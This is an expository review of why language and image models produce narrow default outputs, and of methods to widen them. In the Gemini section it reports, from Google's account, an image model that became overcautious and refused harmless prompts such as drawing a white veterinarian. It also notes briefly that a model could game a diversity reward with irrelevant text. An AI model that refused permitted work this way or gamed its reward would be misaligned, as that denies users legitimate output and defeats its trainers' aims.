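### Repeated names that are not typical

Language models default to a narrow range of names for fictional characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. When they took no steps to vary the names, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. A model's most common name typically belonged to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages.

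In English, Spanish and German, none of the five names the models used most was among the five most popular baby names in official records. In French, Leo led both lists, but the models gave it to 16.6% of characters, while parents gave it to 0.7% of babies.

In a similar example from *Sampling More, Getting Less*, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, in Chile, when Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked it for a random city in the world. Someone asked to name a typical city would be more likely to say Paris or Tokyo.

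A preference for frequent or average examples would not produce Elias or Valparaíso. Elara might be iconic in that it sounds like a name from a story, but raters in these studies didn't judge the names. The studies also didn't compare the models before and after preference training, so they measure how narrow finished models are without showing why.

Given little direction, current models often write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, although the name is uncommon in both literature and web pages. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) looks for a cause in the training data of OLMo 3, an open language model. Of the 78,958 stories used after pretraining, about 3,053 contained at least one of eleven unusual words associated with the lighthouse stories. Those matches make up less than 4% of the stories, yet they have a disproportionate influence on what the model writes.

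The stories came from the training data for both later stages, including the preferred answers in preference pairs, so the finding doesn't show which stage made the name Elias common. The researchers suggest that preference training may have favoured these stories because they are safe and inoffensive, but leave testing this to future work. The typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues proposed could also have contributed, but it amplifies what the reference model already tends to write, so fine-tuning would first have had to make this unusual name likely.

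### How fine-tuning on examples can narrow or widen

Fine-tuning can reduce the variety of a model's answers even if the training examples are varied. Suppose half the examples contain one answer and half another, so two answers drawn at random match 50% of the time. A model trained on a small sample of them might learn a 60–40 split by chance. Its answers would then match 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), and a 40–60 split would give the same figure. Random errors therefore make the model narrower even if they cancel out on average.

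Skobelev and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general formula. Let $p$ be the list of true probabilities, $q$ the model's, and $b$ the average error $\mathbb{E}[q] - p$ over many training runs. The expected chance of a match is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i q_i^2\Big] = \sum_i p_i^2 + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i$$

The second and third terms can't be negative, so they can only add to narrowing. The last term can have either sign. It is negative if the model gives too little probability to common answers and too much to rare ones. If it is negative enough, the model ends up more varied than its target.

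Both outcomes occurred in their experiments. They compared the answers of four small language models, already trained to follow instructions, with those of people in three large opinion surveys. Before further fine-tuning, three of the models were too narrow, with answers that matched each other 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's did. On programming problems, two models were too narrow and two were too varied compared with people's programs.

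Fine-tuning on enough human answers corrected match rates that were too high as well as those that were too low. After roughly 3,000 survey examples, the typical chance of a match was within 10% of the human level for every model and survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could increase the error. One model started close to the human level, but early in fine-tuning on a US survey its answers matched 2.2 times as often as people's, and it recovered only with more data.

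A developer can therefore narrow a model without any ratings by fine-tuning it on too few examples. This narrowing should shrink with more examples, provided they reflect the variety people want. In preference training, however, the ideal solution is itself usually narrower than the reference model, so collecting more ratings would only make the estimate of that solution more accurate.

### Pretraining data, distillation, settings and prompts

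Some defaults are already narrow after pretraining. Cai and colleagues also tested two video models without preference training. ModelScope showed men in about 74% of its videos and VideoCrafter-2 in about 88%. When prompts didn't mention ethnicity, White people appeared in about 97% of ModelScope's videos and 89% of VideoCrafter-2's. The preference-trained version of ModelScope showed men in about 76%, so most of its imbalance came from the original model. This fits Teotia and colleagues' finding that an image model's defaults closely follow the attributes common in its training pictures.

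Distillation, in which a developer trains a faster model to imitate a slower one, can also change a model's defaults. The copy may not reproduce everything the original could do. The base model in Cai and colleagues' main experiment was a distilled copy of VideoCrafter-2. It showed men in 90% of its videos, compared with 88% for the original, and East Asian people in 7 of 420 videos, compared with 21 for the original. These differences are much smaller than those caused by changing the reward, but they arose without any preference data.

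Comparing only VideoCrafter-2 with T2V-Turbo, a finished model based on it, might lead someone to attribute the change in gender balance to the wrong reward model. T2V-Turbo's developers combined distillation with three rewards, including HPSv2.1, and the model showed men in about 92% of its videos. HPSv2.1 alone had moved the distilled copy strongly towards women, so the other two rewards or the details of training must have outweighed it.

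User settings can also affect variety. In Teotia and colleagues' test, a higher guidance scale narrowed an image model's defaults, so a comparison between two versions of a model is fair only if both use the same guidance scale.

The nearest equivalent for text is the sampling temperature, but changing it can't fully restore variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined 14 language models and found that they put most of their probability on a few valid next words. The other valid words were mixed in with a long tail of invalid ones. Raising the temperature makes both the valid and invalid words in that tail more likely, so much of the added variety is nonsense. Discarding unlikely words doesn't solve the problem, because some of them are valid. Much of the narrowing in these models must therefore come from the probabilities they learned.

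Users may contribute to the narrowing by asking for the same things. In *Patterns of Creativity*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024) studied two large collections of prompts, one with about 1.8 million that people wrote for Stable Diffusion in October 2022. Online guides encouraged people to add phrases such as "highly detailed" and "cinematic", which early versions of the model needed to produce good pictures. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic argue that these stock phrases may make generated pictures more alike.

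They measured the originality of the prompts rather than the variety of the pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Formulaic prompts could make an online gallery look uniform even if the model could produce highly varied pictures. But formulaic prompts can't explain why one model draws nearly the same picture each time it receives the same short prompt, or why its preference-trained version draws a narrower range of pictures from an identical list of prompts.

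## Helpfulness weighed against coverage of rare cases

A narrower model can be as useful as a broader one. Most people who enter "a bird" would immediately recognize a songbird on a branch, while a shoebill would puzzle many of them. Whether a typical default serves users well depends largely on how many pictures they see at once and how easily they can get something else.

### The case for the typical answer

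A short prompt gives a model little information, so its best guess is whatever most people who write that prompt want. For "a bird", that is probably the robin-like bird people tend to picture when they hear the word. A typical picture may also suit the user's audience. A teacher making an alphabet poster wants children to say "bird" when they see the picture for B, and if the picture showed a penguin, some would say "penguin".

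In *POET*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 28 people use image generators for creative tasks, such as inventing a video game hero. Many wanted something unusual, but a few deliberately chose conventional pictures. One said she would probably pick a male-looking superhero because she was designing for a wide range of players.

If a model draws a typical bird by default, most people don't have to write "a songbird", and anyone who wants another kind, such as a penguin, can ask for it in a word or two.

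### One picture or four

Suppose that 60% of the people who enter "a bird" want a songbird, 25% a duck, 10% an owl and 5% a penguin. The earlier reference model draws birds in these same proportions. A user is satisfied if at least one picture shows the bird they want.

If the model shows one picture, always drawing a songbird satisfies 60% of users. Drawing each bird in proportion to demand satisfies only

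$$\sum_i p_i^2 = 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 43.5\%$$

The chance that the model's picture matches what the user wants is the same sum as the chance that two outputs match, because in both cases the two are independent draws from the same shares.

If the model shows four pictures, four songbirds still satisfy 60%. Four independent draws satisfy

$$\sum_i p_i\,\big[1 - (1 - p_i)^4\big] \approx 80\%$$

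and one picture of each bird satisfies everyone. The table adds the narrowed model from the earlier example, in which a typicality bias squared the reference model's shares ($\gamma = 2$).

| What the model draws | One picture | Four pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| always a songbird | 60% | 60% |
| the narrowed model | 53.5% | 72.5% |
| each bird in proportion to demand | 43.5% | 80% |
| one of each | – | 100% |

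Narrowing what the model depicts helps users who see one picture but hurts those who see four. Raters and reward models usually evaluate pictures one at a time or in pairs, so training favours the model that does best with one picture, even if the product shows four. Drawing the four pictures independently also serves users unequally, satisfying 97% of the people who want a songbird but only 19% of those who want a penguin.

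Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) report in *T-DIG* that image services typically show four to eight pictures per prompt. They used a version of the Vendi Score to measure how much sets of four pictures differed in the respect that a user had asked to see varied. Two recent models, Qwen-Image and a distilled version of Flux.2, scored 0.12 and 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to about 1.4 different pictures out of four. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored the equivalent of about 1.6. Users made their requests after seeing a default set, so they probably tended to name something that hardly varied. The models may be less narrow in other respects.

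### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every disappointed user is equally disappointed. If only one picture can be shown, a penguin is the better choice only if it matters at least twelve times as much to the people who want it as a songbird does to the others. That is unlikely for birds, but suppose a health leaflet has room for one picture of a rash, and 90% of its readers have light skin. The leaflet should show the rash on dark skin if that would help each dark-skinned reader more than nine times as much as a picture on light skin would help each light-skinned reader.

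The example also leaves out what users do next. If the model always draws a songbird, 40% of users have to write a second prompt, compared with 56.5% if it picks one bird in proportion to demand. Always drawing the typical bird therefore saves users effort if a more specific prompt always works. It is much worse for users who rerun the same prompt, because the 40% who want a different bird will never get it. With proportional draws, users need four pictures on average to get the bird they want (20 for a penguin).

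More specific prompts do not always work, especially prompts to leave something out. A participant in Han and colleagues' study told the generator not to just use Superman as an example, and got pictures full of Superman's features. Earlier tests found similar failures, such as pillows on beds that were supposed to have none. The case for typical defaults is weaker for any model that does not follow such requests.

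Users also don't always know what they want. Many of Han and colleagues' participants started out curious about what the generator would produce and developed firm criteria only later. One was delighted by a design he said he could not have imagined. If a user like this asked for a bird and saw four songbirds, he would have little reason to think of a penguin.

AI-generated pictures also reach people who never wrote a prompt. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes four survey experiments in which each participant looked at six AI-generated faces, described them, and then answered a more general question. It reports that the content of the pictures influenced the answers, and that labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no difference. Participants answered right after seeing the faces, so the experiments can't show how long the influence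 lasts.

A default can reach a large audience. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in 100,000 came from the prompt "a bird", the tools would produce 30,000 birds a week. About 1,500 of them would be penguins if the tools drew birds in proportion to demand, but none would be if they always drew a songbird. No individual user would notice the difference or be able to correct it by rewriting a prompt.

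### Whether users want varied results

Khanuja and colleagues recruited 58 people online to make pictures with a tool that let them specify what should vary. 89% of the participants found asking for variations more useful than accepting the default set. This shows that people like having control, but it doesn't show that they would prefer a more varied default. The participants had also just used a tool designed for requesting variations, which may have made them more enthusiastic.

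Users wanted different kinds of variety even when the prompt was the same. When the prompt was for people sitting at a table with laptops and books, one user wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted people doing different things, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. By the same logic, a set of images that each show a different kind of bird would not help someone who wanted four robins in different light.

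Han and colleagues tested variety more directly by comparing Flux Dev with a version that automatically varied whatever its pictures had in common. Participants rated their satisfaction with the more varied sets 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also needed about 0.9 fewer rounds of prompting, although this difference was not significant at the 5% level.

These results probably overstate the demand for variety in everyday use. The researchers recruited on US college campuses and favoured people who studied creative subjects or knew AI tools. All four task descriptions also mentioned appealing to a range of people. Someone who needs one bird for a slide may be happy with the first picture of a robin. I expect variety to help people looking for ideas, but to offer little benefit to people who just need a usable picture.

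### An argument against a universal taste

Guo and colleagues object to training image models toward what people like on average, which they say serves an "imaginary, abstract person" instead of the actual user. They accept that a population has an average taste, but object when it is imposed on someone who asked for something else. They compare image generators to photo editors, and say it would seem absurd for a photo editor to restrict artistic styles or blur. They also suspect that developers sometimes exclude grim or critical pictures to protect their reputations.

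They also worry that if generators keep favouring cheerful, flawless scenes, people will see too little fear, sadness and anger, which can warn them of danger and help them feel for others. Of the models Guo and colleagues tested, HPSv3 and DanceFlux had the strongest bias against negative emotions.

One argument for training models on rater preferences is that it keeps them safe and pleasant to use. Guo and colleagues agree that models should not produce incitement or discrimination, but argue that pictures of decay, horror or grief are not unsafe in themselves. They say users, not developers, should decide what counts as a good experience.

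Another reply is that blur and similar qualities are technical flaws, and that pleasing the majority by default is practical. Guo and colleagues answer that only one of the qualities they varied, lack of clarity, could be called a flaw, and that photographers often use blur on purpose. They also argue that developers shouldn't sacrifice a minority's experience to the majority's, and don't need to, since models such as Nano Banana can make both polished and unconventional pictures.

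This last point is persuasive for explicit requests. If a model can draw a dim, blurry bus for the person who wants one, nobody else loses anything. But it doesn't settle what to show someone who enters "a bird" and gets one picture, because any choice will disappoint somebody. Guo and colleagues concede that a system may reasonably follow general preferences by default if it obeys explicit requests. The case for typical defaults depends on the same condition, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

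The concession fits less well with their concern about cheerful pictures. Few people ask for a sadder picture when they write an ordinary prompt, so a cheerful default could dominate what viewers see even if the model followed every request.

### People and places

Drawing a songbird whenever the prompt is "a bird" is mostly harmless because viewers are unlikely to conclude that penguins don't exist. A default image for "a Bangladeshi person" can do more harm, since viewers may take it as information about a real group, and members of that group may find it false or demeaning. The most recognizable depiction can also be the least accurate, because outsiders tend to identify a place by its best-known features.

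For *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), Barve, Mao and colleagues generated 1,200 pictures with three models and had GPT-4o check each one against a list of possible negative stereotypes. For nationalities, the pictures showed 36% of the listed stereotypes on average. Pictures for "a Bangladeshi person" often had markets and rural settings, while those for "a French person" had cafés and bakeries.

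The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts, which lowered the figure to 14%. The new prompt for Bangladesh described a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, and the new pictures showed skylines, social events and offices. Barve and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can reduce cultural specificity. The rewriting partly replaced one narrow depiction with another, and the stereotype score doesn't measure which is closer to ordinary life in Bangladesh.

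Barve and colleagues also interviewed 17 people, who said they wanted diversity but often found the stereotyped pictures more recognizable and closer to what they had imagined. One man said that a set of light-skinned women matched his expectation of "a beautiful person", but he preferred a more varied set when he saw it. His reaction is a problem for the argument that a typical picture gives most people what they want, because people may not choose the picture they first imagined once they see the alternatives. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how often this happens.

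Models' defaults also differ too much to all reflect what users want. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with the prompts "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Both models had strong defaults for gender, race and skin tone, but the defaults differed. Unless the two companies have very different users, at least one of these defaults must come from something other than what users want.

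The people depicted may have yet another standard. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) argues that the usual automatic scorers don't capture how communities want generators to portray them. The researchers built a separate scorer for each of three disability communities, and its scores matched the community's own ratings significantly better than widely used measures did. A community may reject a picture that outsiders find typical, or one that is statistically accurate but unflattering.

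Even a good depiction becomes misleading if it is the only one. The complaint about beards in pictures of Pakistan showed that a feature can be common in real life and still be wrong when everyone depicted has it. So the case for variety in pictures of people doesn't depend only on whether each user gets the picture they wanted.

### Gemini's historical figures

Developers can also add variety where it doesn't belong. In February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the feature within about three weeks of its launch.

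Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google wanted the feature to work for its users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

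Raghavan said that Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, but had not allowed for prompts where variety was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Gemini's first mistake was treating every unstated detail as open. The prompts "a Viking" and "a person walking a dog" both leave out ethnicity, but history largely settles it for the Viking. A model has to work out which details the context fixes. Gemini's error was roughly the reverse of replacing a rare case with a typical one, since the prompt implied something typical and the model drew something else.

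The second mistake would be a fault under any policy on defaults. Guo and colleagues and defenders of typical answers both require that users be able to override the default by asking, and users can't do that if a model refuses to draw a white veterinarian.

Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised updated product guidelines and more thorough testing. Raghavan's explanation doesn't include error rates or describe how the tuning worked, so we can't tell from it how hard the distinction is to learn. It also gives no reason to stop generating varied pictures of dog walkers.

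### What OpenAI has said about defaults

A year later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) set out a policy for underspecified prompts. OpenAI wants its model to fill in missing details to suit the context, and to show a relevant range of possibilities instead of always choosing the most common demographics. Users can override this in the prompt or through their personalization settings. OpenAI says there is no single correct balance and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region. It wants defaults to eventually reflect each user's location.

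Defaults based on location could make pictures more familiar to users outside the United States and Europe, but not necessarily more varied, because the model could have a different narrow default for each country.

The addendum also reports tests on prompts such as "a doctor". Men made up 79% of the individuals the new model drew, down from 86% for its predecessor, DALL·E 3. The share of White people fell from 90% to 67%. However, for 54% of the prompts, the model drew the same gender in all twenty attempts. If every prompt had independently produced men 79% of the time, only about 1% of prompts would have had the same gender in all twenty. Many prompts therefore have a very narrow default, which the overall split does not show.

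Pictures of groups were more balanced. Men made up 56% of the people in them, and every group prompt produced both men and women. A group picture can show several kinds of people, just as a set of four pictures can show different birds.

OpenAI also tested for the kind of mistake Gemini had made, using prompts such as "the founding fathers", which have a historically correct answer. The people in the new model's pictures had the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. A model can therefore widen some of its defaults without making more errors of this kind, at least on OpenAI's own test. The test also included "a stereotypical Indian person", for which OpenAI counts the stereotype as correct because the user asked for it.

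OpenAI's 2026 documents contain less about defaults. Neither its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on who appears when a prompt doesn't specify. Both focus on blocking harmful pictures and marking images as AI-generated. OpenAI may still run its earlier tests, but readers can't tell from these documents whether the defaults have widened or narrowed since 2025.

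Outside researchers have filled a small part of the gap. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 on scenes from software companies. In group pictures, GPT Image 2 had no significant tendency to draw more men, and Imagen 4 had a modest one. Both models drew a wider range of people when prompted for a group than for one engineer.

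## Ways to widen what models depict

A developer can try to widen what a model depicts by default by changing the ratings, the reward, the training data or the way people prompt the finished model. Changing the ratings addresses the proposed cause most directly, but researchers have mostly tested changes at the later stages.

### Changing what raters judge

Asking raters which picture is better combines two questions, how well each picture matches the prompt and how much the rater likes it. Asking them separately would show whether raters prefer a robin for the prompt "a bird" because it seems a more accurate answer or because they like robins. A developer could then use the liking scores only to compare pictures of the same species, which would reward sharp feathers without favoring robins over other birds.

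Some datasets, including HelpSteer and one of the main image datasets, already ask raters about different qualities separately. But raters' opinions of one quality can still influence their answers about another. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, people ranked attractive faces higher even when asked about image fidelity. No one appears to have trained one image model on combined ratings and another on separate ratings to compare the variety of their images.

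Hall and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from both inside and outside the group depicted, but this too is untested as a way to widen what a model depicts. It would help little if the developer pooled all the ratings. Suppose 80% of raters always choose the songbird and 20% always choose the penguin. A reward model trained on the pooled choices learns a score gap of log 4, about 1.39. At $\beta = 0.1$, preference training multiplies the songbird's odds by $4^{10}$, about a million, so the model almost never depicts penguins. If the developer instead trained one copy of the model on each group's ratings and took a fifth of the pictures from the copy trained on the minority's ratings, about a fifth would show penguins.

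The separate scorers for three disability communities show that groups' scores can be kept apart, but a scorer changes what a generator draws only if a developer uses it for training or filtering.

### Judging whole sets

Raters could also judge whole sets of outputs, since a rater who sees one pair at a time can't reward variety. People are poor at judging variety in images unless they know which attribute to look at. They did better with text when Zhang and colleagues told them what to compare, such as the setup and punchline of a joke, and had them rate pairs of outputs from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". Raters agreed moderately on poems (0.54) and strongly on stories (0.87) and jokes (0.86).

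Khanuja and colleagues avoid the scoring problem by using people's requests for variation. They use a language model to generate more requests like these, then use the generated requests to train a model to carry out such requests. People's reactions to whole sets have therefore already influenced training, though as requests rather than ratings. Training an image model directly on people's ratings of sets appears to be untested.

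### Correcting the reward

A developer can correct the reward model without changing the ratings. ProtoScore makes this correction for typical subjects, but its tests covered judging pictures, not training a generator. Chen and colleagues went further and trained an image model with their method, D²-Align.

HPSv2.1, like the CLIP model it started from, compares a picture's list of numbers with the prompt's list. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered a glossy picture's inflated score, which suggested that a change to the prompt's list could offset the reward model's bias. Instead of searching for the right words, D²-Align learns a list $b$ that it combines with the prompt's list $e$:

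$$e_+ = \frac{e + b}{\|e + b\|}, \qquad e_- = \frac{e - b}{\|e - b\|}, \qquad \tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

HPSv2.1 scores a picture using the corrected list $\tilde{e}$ instead of $e$. Chen and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.5, which makes $\tilde{e}$ roughly $e + 2b$ when $b$ is small.

Training has two stages. The first keeps the image generator fixed and adjusts $b$ to make the generator's pictures score as highly as possible. The correction starts to work reliably after about 2,000 steps. The second stage keeps $b$ fixed and trains the generator on the corrected score.

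The table compares the result with Flux Dev, the starting model, and with ordinary training by Flow-GRPO. Lower is better for face similarity, and higher is better for everything else.

| Measure | Flux Dev | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align | D²-Align with CLIP added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPSv2.1 score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| GenEval (correct objects) | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 | 0.660 |
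| Face similarity | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.251 | 0.237 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 | 0.247 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.636 | 0.631 |
| Tone variety | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 | 0.418 |

D²-Align raised the HPSv2.1 score less than Flow-GRPO did, but it kept nearly all of Flux Dev's accuracy with objects and had the highest win rate in a user study. A learned $b$ worked better than hand-picked words such as "realistic", and adding it to other training methods also improved their balance of quality and variety.

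It is less clear what the correction fixes. The first stage uses no ratings, so the program has no information about which features HPSv2.1 overrates. Because $b$ comes from the starting model's pictures, it may represent whatever those pictures have in common, and the second stage would then reward the generator for keeping it. That would protect variety much as a penalty for moving away from the reference model would. But it would not help if the reference model already drew twelve songbirds for every penguin. The variety tests can't settle this, because DivGenBench doesn't count species.

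### Rewarding answers that differ

Other methods reward variety as well as quality, though the two described here train only text models. DivPO builds preference pairs that favor a rare, high-quality answer over a common, low-quality one. DARLING multiplies an answer's quality score by a score for how much it differs from the model's other answers.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one model to behave differently under six numbered roles. Each role's instruction gives only its number, such as "You are role 1", and doesn't describe a personality. Each role answers the same prompt, and a program measures how much each answer differs from the most similar of the other five. An answer earns a reward for this difference only if its quality score passes a threshold, which the program sets from five of the starting model's answers to that prompt. Without the threshold,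 a model could earn the reward by writing something irrelevant or switching languages.

On open-ended chat prompts, MoDA raised the average distance between answers from 0.132 to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. Average accuracy on seven general tests, run without a role in the prompt, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. A user who wants one good answer can leave out the role, so the method is a reasonable fit for products that sometimes show one output and sometimes several.

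The gains were smaller on other tasks. When the model proposed future scientific papers, the distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 and the quality score fell from 4.25 to 3.96. In a version that reasons before answering, variety on one creative benchmark tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Giving the untrained model the six roles was much less effective, and training on variety alone ruined accuracy when the model answered in its roles.

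When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six, while MoDA's roles named six different books. But four of those titles contained the word "night", including *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, so the answers were less independent than they appear. *To Kill a Mockingbird* also fits the prompt better than most of the alternatives.

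### Annotating the training data

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) address narrowing caused by fine-tuning. They argue that a fine-tuning dataset teaches a model both how to write a good answer and which subjects to write about. The first is useful, but the second can replace the wide range of subjects learned in pretraining with the narrower range in the fine-tuning examples.

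Their method separates the two by putting short annotations in front of the text, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad". It has three steps:

1. During pretraining, the model learns to write the annotations as well as the text, so it learns which subjects occur and how often.
2. During fine-tuning, the model sees an annotation before each answer, but the program ignores errors in predicting the annotation. Training therefore improves the answers while leaving the choice of subject largely as it was.
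3. In use, the model first writes an annotation and then an answer that follows it.

Springer and colleagues measured variety in stories by the entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Entropy is higher when the stories are spread more evenly over more possibilities. Their largest model scored 8.56 after ordinary pretraining and 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. The annotated version scored 8.30 after fine-tuning, so it lost about a sixth as much entropy. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was nearly unchanged, at 62.3% compared with 62.4%.

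Another experiment varied the number of topics in the fine-tuning stories from 5 to 48. With fewer topics, the ordinary model wrote a narrower range of stories, but the annotated model's range depended much less on the data.

The main drawback is that a developer has to annotate the pretraining data from the start. Adding annotations only during fine-tuning produced about as much variety as ordinary fine-tuning. Skipping them when generating stories also removed most of the benefit, lowering the score from 8.30 to 7.01. The largest model had 2.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the experiments did not include training on ratings.

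In principle, the same approach could limit the effect of raters. If preference training also left the annotations unchanged, raters could improve how a model draws a penguin without making it draw penguins less often. An image model would need captions that name the species, and it would still depict species in the proportions found in its captions.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

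Users can get more variety without retraining the model. In Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with the typicality bias, the user replaces "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most likely response to any request, which is a particular joke when the user asks for one joke and a range of jokes when the user asks for a distribution.

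One test of this used US states. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for each state, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the state's name appears in a large collection of pretraining text. When asked directly for one state, models mostly answered California or Texas.

The table gives the average variety of creative writing across the models tested. A score of 0 means all the answers have the same meaning, and 100 is the maximum.

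| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling increased variety by 1.6 to 2.1 times, but a plain list without probabilities produced 59% to 89% of that gain. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes, scoring single answers 1.83 on a four-point scale, the list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. For stories, the list scored almost the same as single answers (2.76 compared with 2.74), and adding probabilities clearly raised the score, to 3.06. The basic version of the method lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

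Zhang and colleagues also followed one family of models through training. When the model was asked directly for poems, its poems scored 20.8 for variety after fine-tuning and 10.8 after preference training, compared with 45.4 for the pretrained model. With Verbalized Sampling, the score stayed around 30 throughout, so the finished model could still write much more varied poems than it did by default. Most of the loss happened before preference training began, and a bias in ratings can't explain that part.

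### Whether the probabilities matter

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found that simply asking a model for every answer it can think of works about as well as Verbalized Sampling, or better. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total, so repeated answers do not raise it.

On 50 answers to open-ended prompts, GPT-4o scored 11.0% of the maximum (set for 200 answers) with the simple request and 8.7% when the request also asked for probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.0% and 9.2%. When Liu and colleagues used the original Verbalized Sampling instructions, GPT-4o scored 7.3% with or without the probabilities. On questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, asking for probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o.

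Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Gacha Decoding* that plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried. They suggest that their results differ from Zhang and colleagues' because they tuned the list's length and collected up to 512 answers per prompt, many more than earlier studies. Most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling probably comes from the list, because a model with its previous answers in context can avoid repeating them.

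Asking for a list can lower the quality of the answers. When Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers from a randomly chosen model, asking for all of them at once doubled the number of distinct answers from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Answers further down a list tended to be worse. Asking for a single answer is better when someone needs only one good one.

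### Lists and dice for image prompts

Image services often have a language model expand a short prompt into a detailed description before the image model draws it. Text methods such as Verbalized Sampling can therefore vary the pictures by varying the descriptions. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* reports that Zhang and colleagues tried this with "Astronaut on a Horse". Descriptions from ordinary prompting produced similar photorealistic desert scenes, while those from Verbalized Sampling produced styles including watercolour and baroque painting. The comparison was an illustration and included no scores.

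Geng and colleagues compared several methods for expanding prompts, including Verbalized Sampling. Their own method, Gacha Decoding, produced more varied pictures than any of the others at similar quality. It first has a language model list the decisions that a picture requires. For "a bird", these might be the species, the setting and the posture. The model lists options for the first decision, a random number generator picks one, and the model lists options for the next decision based on that choice. If the generator picks a penguin, the settings might include an ice floe and a zoo, but probably not a branch.

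The random number generator matters because language models are bad at making random choices. With Claude Opus 4.8 expanding the prompts, Gacha Decoding's pictures had a Vendi Score of 8.2 for sets of 128. When the model, instead of the generator, picked from its list of options, the score fell to 5.5. Listing complete plans and picking one at random scored 7.5, so a simpler method gave most of the benefit for images. The full method also needs several language model calls per picture.

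Giving every option equal odds may produce more variety than users want. In the earlier example, where each user wants one of four birds, giving each bird a 25% chance would satisfy only 25% of users with one picture, compared with 43.5% if the model draws birds in proportion to demand. With four pictures, equal odds give every user a 68% chance of seeing the bird they want. Proportional draws satisfy 80% of users overall, but only 19% of those who want a penguin.

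*Mine, Sample, Render* (Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic, 2026) describes a method that bases the mix of attributes in generated pictures on a collection of real ones. A language model compares small groups of the real pictures to find which attributes vary, then labels the whole collection with them. For each new picture, a program samples a combination of attributes according to how often they occur together, and an image model draws a picture with those attributes. The paper reports that this method gets more varied pictures from current image models.

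A test on weather reports shows why the sampling has to happen outside the model. A language model working from a prompt alone wrote reports that covered 21% of the combinations of weather conditions in real records. Giving the model all the source reports raised coverage only to 24%, while sampling the conditions first raised it to 68%. However, the method needs a suitable collection of examples and copies any skew in it. If photographers mostly post perched birds, most of the new pictures will also show perched birds.

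A cruder option is to randomly change the numbers that represent the prompt inside the image model. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) does this because image models produced less varied pictures as prompts grew longer. The changes made the pictures more varied while keeping them close to the prompt's meaning, but a user can't choose what varies.

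### Which methods address a typicality bias

Some methods would stop raters' preferences from changing what a model draws, while others would only make the outputs more varied after the model's range has already narrowed.

| Method | Effect on a preference for typical examples | Evidence for images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate questions for match and liking | could keep it out of the reward | no test of the effect on variety |
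| Scores kept by group | keeps a majority's preference from erasing a minority's | tested in scorers only |
| ProtoScore | trains the judge against it | tested as a judge only |
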